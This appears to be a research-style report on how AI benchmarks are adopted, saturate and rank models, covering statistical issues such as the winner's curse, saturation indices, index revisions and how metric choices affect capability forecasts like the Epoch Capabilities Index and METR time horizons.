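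**Agreement at launch** would be the correlation between the ranking in the benchmark's first published version and the consensus ranking on that date. Zhu and colleagues' method of scoring each model on all the other benchmarks could provide the consensus ranking, as long as it used only results available at the time. Researchers should calculate agreement separately for all models and for the leading ones, and record whether the top model in the consensus ranking also came first on the new benchmark.

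To correct for measurement noise, researchers can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two rankings' reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.5 / √(0.6 × 0.95), or about 0.66.

The analysis could then separate agreement from self-promotion with a model such as

log-odds of adoption = developer's usual rate + β × agreement + γ × own advantage + controls

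A developer's "own advantage" is how many places higher its best model ranks on the new benchmark than in the consensus. For example, a developer whose best model is third in the consensus and first on the new benchmark has an own advantage of 2. β should be positive if developers adopt benchmarks that confirm the consensus ranking, and γ should be positive if they adopt benchmarks that rank their own models higher than the consensus does.

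The controls would include the best score at launch, the number of questions, the cost of a run, the subject and format, whether the code runs, the authors' prominence, and any funding from a developer. Quality is the hardest to control for, since it affects both agreement and adoption. Audits like the one by Wang and colleagues are useful because they check the tasks for faults without considering which model comes first. Counting faults that users have already reported would be misleading. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), benchmarks with documented problems averaged 51.5 months old, compared with 30.9 months for the others, perhaps because people had had more time to find their faults.

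Some ignored benchmarks will have launched with results for too few models. Researchers could fill the gaps by running open-weight models from that time, which are still available. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to test models on 56 benchmarks, or roughly 19 hours per benchmark. They limited each benchmark to 1,000 questions and left out tasks with several turns, so agentic tests would take much more computing time. Their published results could also help establish the consensus ranking for older models.

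A study would need about 85 benchmarks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between agreement and adoption, and about 194 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Both sizes are feasible, given that Wang and colleagues audited 168 benchmarks. A β close to zero in a study of that size would be strong evidence against the idea that developers select for agreement. The study could not show whether makers abandoned drafts because the wrong model won, since those drafts never reach the sample.

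## What happens to benchmarks that upset the order or stop separating the leaders?

No one has run that study yet, so the closest evidence is what happened to individual benchmarks that upset the order or stopped separating the leaders. People kept using some of them. In autumn 2026, three public rankings disagreed about which company had the best model.

Two of them, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* and the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), combine scores on several sets of tasks, many of them modelled on professional work. The third is Arena, the vote-based leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Its mid-November standings appear in a Chinese weekly summary, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The table ranks three companies by their best model.

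| Company | Vals Index, 6 October | Intelligence Index v5, 27 October | Arena, 9–15 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 4 or lower |

Timing explains part of this. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index with 59 points the day after version 5 came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind the leader when version 5 launched, so timing doesn't explain why OpenAI had no models in Arena's top eight in mid-November. Five of those eight were from Anthropic, two from Google and one from Meta.

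That month, Souissi (2026) also noted in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in people's votes. Souissi tracked both rankings and didn't treat either as broken. This is easier to do when two rankings are meant to measure different things, because a disagreement then doesn't have to mean that either is wrong.

The disagreement is also smaller than the gap in ranks makes it look. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena with 1526 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 27th with 1482. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points higher than another has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning a vote between them. With a 44-point lead, Gemini 4 Carbon would have a 56% chance of beating Claude Opus 4.8.

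### Tests that every leader failed

All the leading models at first scored poorly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI's o3 scored far higher at the end of 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) included ARC-AGI results in their 2025 model cards.

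The benchmark survived four years of very low scores. But it appeared in model cards after o3's success, when developers had good results to report, so the history is as consistent with self-promotion as with a preference for hard tests. It is also weak evidence against the idea that benchmarks get adopted because they agree with the existing ranking, since a test on which every model scores close to zero doesn't contradict that ranking.

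The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts models in unfamiliar games without instructions. Early results reposted on the forum Elektrine put GPT-5.4 at 0.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.2%, and Grok 4.20 at 0.0%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard scaffold keeps only the notes a model chooses to carry forward, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

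Across six settings for how much the model reasons, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard scaffold and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the other. Whether the benchmark is close to saturation therefore depends on the scaffold, which is separate from the games themselves. Someone could choose a scaffold to make a particular model look dominant or beatable. ARC Prize will publish both results with labels and is already considering what the next generation of the test should measure.

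SimpleBench, a set of just over 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning, also owed much of its appeal to a surprising result. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and for a long time no model matched them. The makers have now crossed out the claim that people outperform models on their website, along with the line giving the then leading model, Claude Fable, 81.9%. The 1.8-point human lead over Claude Fable was smaller than the standard error of a score near 82% on 200 questions, which is about 2.7 points. Nine other people might also have scored higher or lower.

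### Do tests built from failures reorder the models?

Many benchmark makers now start from questions that models get wrong. Which questions they discard determines whether this changes the ranking or only lowers the scores. For example, model A might solve 600 of 1,000 draft questions and model B 500, with 400 solved by both.

| Questions kept | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
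| Those that at least one model failed | 600 | 33% | 17% |
| Those that B failed | 500 | 40% | 0% |
| Those that A failed | 400 | 0% | 25% |
| Those that both failed | 300 | 0% | 0% |

If benchmark builders test questions on two models, A and the weaker B, and remove only those that both solved, each model loses the same number of correct answers, so their order can't change. Keeping only the questions that A failed reduces A's score to zero and puts B ahead if it solved any of them. Keeping only those that both failed gives both models zero, so the benchmark can't rank them. These results are only approximate in practice, because real models don't give the same answer every time. Models that weren't used to filter the questions can move up or down the ranking.

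Humanity's Last Exam used the strictest rule, removing any question that a leading model answered correctly in pre-release testing (Texas A&M, 2026). GPT-4o then scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. For any model used in that testing, such a low score mostly reflects luck on a second attempt, so the order at launch meant little. The exam became more informative once newer models could answer a good share of it, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reaching roughly 40% to 50%.

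*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) used a milder rule for a test of questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For a seed question to qualify, at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd. The last condition favours results that clash with what people believe about the models, so it is almost the reverse of a filter for agreement with those beliefs.

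The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. Five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model answered its variants correctly every time, the same five averaged 85.8%. The lowest score among 12 representative models under this rule was 18.6%.

A test made of leading models' blunders lowered the scores but still left two of the usual companies in front. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra first, GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon third. This ranking favours shared ability as the explanation, since Kelly and colleagues had set out to find embarrassing failures. The choice of questions also wasn't aimed at the new leaders in particular, because the five models in the trial were older ones, such as GPT-5.5 and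 Claude Opus 4.7. Google published a test that a competitor won, which is slight evidence against the idea that developers only release tests that make them look good.

A similar-looking rule can do the opposite. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics questions, accepted a question only if at most three of five models solved it. If the strongest model fails a question that the other four solve, the Leipzig rule discards it, while the rule for Humanity's First Exam keeps it. The Leipzig rule selects hard questions, as intended, but it also removes some evidence of odd gaps in strong models.

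Artificial Analysis took the gentlest approach with CritPt, a set of physics problems, by dropping the 30 of 70 questions that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both were among the seven, they would have scored about 84% and 78% on the full set, so the cut widened the gap from 6 points to 11 without changing the order. The wider gap looks more convincing but is hardly any stronger as evidence, because the cut added no information and raised the standard error of the difference from about 7 points to about 10, treating each score as a single run.

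### An index of saturation

Saturated tests raise a different problem for the agreement hypothesis. If the leaders are tied, the test can neither confirm their order nor upset it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study led by Mubashara Akhtar and Anka Reuel, turns this into a number. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and asks how large the gap is relative to its standard error:

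SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is an "effective" sample size. S is 1 when the top five are exactly level and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

If the best score is 0.92, the fifth-best is 0.90 and the effective sample is 100, the standard error is √(0.0736/100 + 0.09/100), or about 0.040. R is then 0.02/0.040, or about 0.49, and S is about 0.78, which counts as high. In general, S reaches 0.7 when the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. This is a much stricter test than a lack of statistical significance at the usual 95% level, which includes gaps of up to 1.96 standard errors and values of S as low as 0.02.

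By default, the researchers set the effective sample to the square root of the number of questions, so that very large tests don't dominate the result. An effective sample of 100 therefore means a test with 10,000 questions. If all 10,000 counted in full, R in the example would be 4.9 and S would be practically zero.

The choice can decide whether a real benchmark counts as saturated. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* lists ten SWE-bench Verified leaders, with scores from 80.9% down to 76.2%. Using the tenth-place score in place of the fifth overstates the gap, but S is still 0.86 with the default setting, which would put the benchmark among the highly saturated ones. Counting all 500 tasks in full lowers S to 0.04, which would put it well outside that group.

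S also doesn't distinguish a test that the leaders have solved from one that they all fail. The four early scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 0.0% to 0.3%. If we treat those scores as simple accuracy and assume an effective sample of 100, S would be about 0.74, although the models had solved almost nothing. The study defines saturation as scores that are close together and near the ceiling, and stagnation as scores that are close together but not near it. But it uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so S can't separate the two cases.

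### What goes with saturation

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which means they did little to separate the best five models, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. The sample leans towards popular benchmarks, because any benchmark drawn from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, which also tended to be older. Tests with more questions were less saturated too, but the formula partly guarantees this, because the same gap in scores counts for more when a test has more questions.

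Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference. This result is tentative because only eight of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, so a single benchmark moves that group's rate by 12.5 percentage points. But it makes sense, since models can still get better at a task when developers can't train on the questions.

Saturation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how often a benchmark appeared in developers' technical reports. If developers kept quoting the tests that best displayed an established order, they should have quoted the saturated ones less. Habit and the wish to compare new models with old ones could both explain why they apparently didn't, as could slow reactions, since the reports go back to January 2022.

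A stricter scoring rule can make the leaders easier to separate on a saturated test without adding new questions. On Humanity's First Exam, the five leading models score between 96% and 98%, which gives an S of about 0.85. When a family counts only if every answer in it is right, the same five score between 80.5% and 92.4%, and S falls to about 0.48. Changing the rule also gave the test's makers another choice they could make after seeing which model ranks first.

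### Why the model on top looks better than it is

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, saying that many of its tests were faulty and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Neither complaint was about which model ranked first. Even with both flaws fixed, the benchmark would have too few tasks to show which model was leading.

Suppose two coding models would each solve 78% of all possible tasks. On a sample of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so one model will usually score higher by luck. If their errors are independent, the higher score will exceed 78% by about one point on average (the standard error divided by √π). Each score is unbiased by itself, but selecting the higher one to quote introduces a bias. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the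 one who overestimated the value most.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, using 173 entries' results on its 500 tasks. They repeated the same procedure 5,000 times: they drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the entries on that draw, and recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full test. After rescaling for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high.

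Two further checks support the method. When the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation where they knew the true scores, it cut the winner's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21.

An error of 0.9 points is large compared with the usual increase in the top score. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9. The order of the models is even less certain, since the two tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the top tier because their plausible ranks overlap. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated error for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 of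 the benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier.

An adopter who applies an agreement filter, trusting a new coding test only if it ranks the current leader of SWE-bench Verified first, would reject most repeats of SWE-bench Verified itself with new tasks of the same kind. The 30% figure is probably a little low, because draws of 268 tasks are noisier than a fresh set of 500 would be, but with two entries tied for the lead it could hardly exceed 50%.

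Adding tasks reduces the bias slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.3 would take nine times as many tasks, or 4,500. Private test sets have this bias too, because it comes from chance rather than leaked questions.

### Changing the tests in an index

The owner of an index can influence the consensus more than the maker of any single benchmark, because replacing one test with another can change the overall order. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index repeatedly in 2026. In version 4.0, released in January, it removed three of the four most popular benchmarks in the 2025 model announcements: MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat describes them as staples of AI companies' marketing.

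The top score on the Artificial Analysis benchmark fell from 73 to 50 after a revision, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The revision left more room for scores to rise, but the three leaders were still only two points apart, with GPT-5.2 at 50, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48.

Artificial Analysis mostly cites difficulty and realism as reasons for its changes. In June it moved to harder versions of two agentic tests that would "better separate frontier models". In September it dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. It came closer to checking for agreement with the existing ranking in August, when it replaced the AI models that grade some answers and reported that most scores had moved by less than a point and that "the same models hold the top of the leaderboard". But it had picked the new grader for its agreement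 with human judgement, not for the ranking it produced.

Version 5, in October, was the biggest revision since January. Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two, revised three and kept four. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. The table shows which model led each test at launch.

| Test | Status | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
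| FrontierCode 2.0 | New | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | New | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Revised | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Revised | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Revised | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Briefcase | Kept | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kept | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| AutomationBench-AA | Kept | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
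| GDP.pdf | Kept | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |

One of the two overall leaders came first on all five new or revised tests, and neither came first on any of the four that stayed. If those five first places had been distributed at random among the nine tests, the chance of all five falling on the new or revised ones would be 1 in 126. At first sight, this is the pattern an agreement filter would produce.

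There are good reasons not to make much of this pattern. The new and revised tests carry 65% of the weight, so a model that wins them is likely to be an overall leader for that reason alone. Someone looking through the results afterwards could also find many other patterns, which makes the 1 in 126 less impressive than it sounds. The pattern lasted only a day, until Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on four of the nine tests, three of them new or revised, so Artificial Analysis's choice of tests hadn't locked in the original leaders. It would also be odd to keep four tests on which four other models came first if the aim were to confirm the ranking.

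Version 5 did change the standing of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best of them was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. Some of that increase comes from harder tests, which spread all the scores further apart. The gap between the lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Proportional increases of that size would widen a 3-point gap to only 4 to 6 points.

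So the new mix of tests did put open-weight models at a disadvantage. They may be weaker at the scientific and coding work that the index now emphasises, in which case the index has changed what it measures. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% against GPT-6 Astra's 63%. Or their developers may have trained more closely for the public tests. That advantage would shrink now that 60% of the index uses private questions or hidden answers, and the new version would have removed a distortion. Scoring the same models on public and private questions of the same kind would help to tell the two explanations apart. Raschka, who keeps a dated gallery of the scores, warns that differences between versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as changes in the models.

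## What does choosing metrics after the fact do to capability forecasts?

Changing tests causes more trouble for forecasts than for rankings, because a forecaster needs a measure that means the same thing for years. Forecasters usually plot the best score at each date, fit a line or curve, and extend it. They normally choose the measure, the start date and the shape of the curve after seeing the past scores. This is postdictive metric choice, and it is hard to avoid when the forecast depends on a past trend.

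Most single benchmarks saturate too quickly for long forecasts, so forecasters often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or METR's time horizon, which is based on tasks of different lengths. METR is a research group that tests how well models work on their own.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI gives each model one number. Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks to calculate it in June 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, which the researchers applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

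score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program fits all the Cs, Ds and αs together, without hand-rated difficulties, so that the predicted scores are close to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. If models that score well elsewhere score poorly on a benchmark, its D goes up, and a model that does well on it gets a higher C. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark still end up on one scale, because other models were tested on the benchmarks used for each.

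The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to zero. Epoch AI uses a different scale for the public index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On the researchers' scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, the formula would predict 39% for GPT-4o and 79% for GPT-5.

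*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is roughly 13 to 16 points a year on the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is assigned a score of 130. The top ECI score was 154 in December 2025, according to the prediction market site Manifold. In March 2026, traders in its market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought 170 to 175 was the most likely range for the end of the year.

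The consensus ranking somewhat influences the index. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are already widely used, and the researchers checked that the index broadly matched their experience of the models, such as by ranking GPT-5 above o3.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt many of them and averages the times of the successful attempts, but has to estimate times for the other tasks.

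Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the chance that the model completes a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 71 minutes.

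In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR now estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, its most recent listed addition, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

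### How much evidence do 17 agreeing tests provide?

Epoch AI's benchmarks overlap heavily, with a typical correlation of 0.73 between them. Rapid progress on 17 benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than 17 independent confirmations would be.

A standard formula gives the size of the overlap. If n scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of r, their average has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of k independent scores has a variance of 1/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of benchmarks:

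k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 17 / (1 + 16 × 0.73) = 1.3

By this measure, 17 benchmarks provide little more evidence than one. Adding more benchmarks with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent benchmarks above 1/0.73, or about 1.4.

This discount applies if the benchmarks share a bias, such as a familiar question format or training aimed at popular tests. If they share only ability, their agreement is the signal a forecaster wants, and averaging their scores reduces noise. Suppose 73% of the variation in each benchmark's scores is shared and the rest is independent noise. If all the shared variation comes from ability, ability accounts for 98% of the variation in the average of 17 benchmarks. But if 20 of those 73 percentage points come from a common bias, ability accounts for only 71%, and adding more tests of the same kind would barely raise that share.

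The earlier evidence favours shared ability as the main reason for the agreement, so 1.3 is probably much too pessimistic. A constant bias also matters less for a forecast than for a score, since it raises every point on the trend equally. But if developers prepare more thoroughly for popular benchmarks each year, the bias grows, and all 17 can overstate the rate of progress. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight models are more heavily optimised for benchmarks than closed ones, which would make the gap between them look too small.

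### Why smooth trends can mislead

When a forecaster chooses a measure because its history is smooth, some of that smoothness may be luck. Suppose 20 measures have equally noisy straight-line trends, with independent errors and six data points each. The smoothest will typically show only about 40% of its true scatter. If the forecaster chooses that one, its future errors will be about two and a half times as large as its past suggests, even if the trend continues.

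METR's revisions are evidence against this kind of selection. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that expanding the test from 170 tasks to 228 made the long-run trend slightly less straight. But the change also shows how much a trend depends on the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid criteria for choosing them.

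The start date affects the forecast even more. The table projects a 12-hour horizon from February 2026 one year forward, using the doubling times METR published with the new tasks.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours |

Each row is defensible, since a longer series has more data and a shorter one gives more weight to reasoning models. Even a rule for finding the turning point can be unreliable. The procedure that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses to detect sudden accelerations gave a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration. On the real data, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just below the paper's threshold of 2.

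Analysts also choose the shape of the success curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to fit failures on easy tasks. Using other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

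METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. A version with the same β for every model did best. Predicting those results well is a better reason to choose a curve than producing a smooth trend, because the test uses data that did not shape the curve.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about metrics and trends concerns emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

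Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If an answer has ten parts, each independently correct with probability p, and the scoring rule gives credit only when all ten are right, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each part is right | Chance that all ten are right |
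|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a metric gives credit only for fully correct answers, steady improvement on the parts of a task looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3 models' arithmetic improved much more smoothly with scale when nearly right answers also got credit. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a harsh enough metric.

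The harsh metric is still valid, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. Someone who needs the whole number cares about the second column, where the jump is real. The smooth metric helps only if a forecaster can work out in advance what it implies for the harsh one, which requires knowing how many parts an answer has and whether mistakes occur together. Choosing partial credit because it gives a smooth line would also be choosing a metric after seeing the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that later work by Schaeffer and colleagues found that performance is more predictable under some metrics than others.

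The ECI's S-shaped curve is one way to turn sudden rises on individual benchmarks into steady progress. It works less well when nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, because many different difficulty estimates then fit the data about equally well. The researchers think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, forecasts based on those estimates would predict that models will solve these benchmarks later than they do.

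### What forecasters lose by dropping tests

Dropping benchmarks whose results differ from the rest can hide uneven progress. If scores rise by 10 points a year on 16 benchmarks and by 2 points a year on four others, the average gain is 8.4 points. Without the four slow ones, the average is 10 and the variation disappears, so the forecast shows faster progress with less uncertainty.

There can also be good reason to drop a test that contains real information. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. On four of the five that METR used, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and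 METR thinks the gain is probably real because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation. Excluding the public tasks would have been a reasonable precaution, but it would have removed most of the evidence for that strength.

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how old tests can hide a jump in capability. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied a version of the ECI method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. In June, it reported that the model's ability to exploit known software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

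Many people thought the two models were about equal. Some had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others relied on nearly saturated benchmarks. The gap became clear on newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. An index limited to established benchmarks would probably have missed much of it.

But Epoch AI built its index after Anthropic announced the model, so it chose the tests and the start of the trend with a particular claim in mind. It also had to estimate what share of ExploitGym's flaws anyone could exploit in the required way. It used 65% and reported similar results for any figure of 50% or more. That makes the finding more credible, but it doesn't show whether another start date would give seven months.

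Whether a model is ahead of trend also depends on which models it is compared with. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi relays an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos was ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models on the general ECI, but not ahead of the trend for all companies. Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether that analysis meant much. A model can therefore be ahead of its own company's trend without showing that progress at the frontier has sped up.

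### Forecasts made before the results

The best check on this is forecasts that people made before they knew the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The organisers had already chosen the benchmarks, so nobody could drop an inconvenient one later. The starting scores below include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

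| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. Forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too little on Cybench and OSWorld.

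Respondents underestimated the Cybench score, which reached 82%, partly because many expected companies to avoid scrutiny by not publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark. Some results also depended on which models had been tested. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better.

The forecasters were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. A roughly accurate forecast of a benchmark trend therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of the outcomes people care about.

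Older forecasts were less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, were especially likely to underestimate AI progress.

Choosing the metric afterwards can let critics or supporters make the same forecast look bad or good. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Yet coding time horizons, which also measure software ability, were about on pace for a central version of the scenario's timeline model.

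Sometimes a measure reaches its limit before the forecast is due. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile and 40 as the 80th. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours. After METR's result for Opus 4.6 in February, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, raised the guess to more than 100 hours. METR's tasks can't be used to distinguish between the 24-hour and 100-hour forecasts, because both are above the tasks' 16-hour limit.

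### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, with problems that can take a specialist several days. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or 6.25% according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. By late December, the record had risen to 18.8%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which means it missed one of the 41 private problems in the revised test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

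In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* market gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. They considered 60% to 70% the most likely range.

Simply extrapolating the 2025 scores would not have given the right answer either. The log-odds in the table are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score of p. On this scale, the ECI's S-shaped curve becomes a straight line.

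| What stays constant each month | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | About 40% |
| Gain in log-odds | About 65% |
| Percentage growth in the score | More than 100% |

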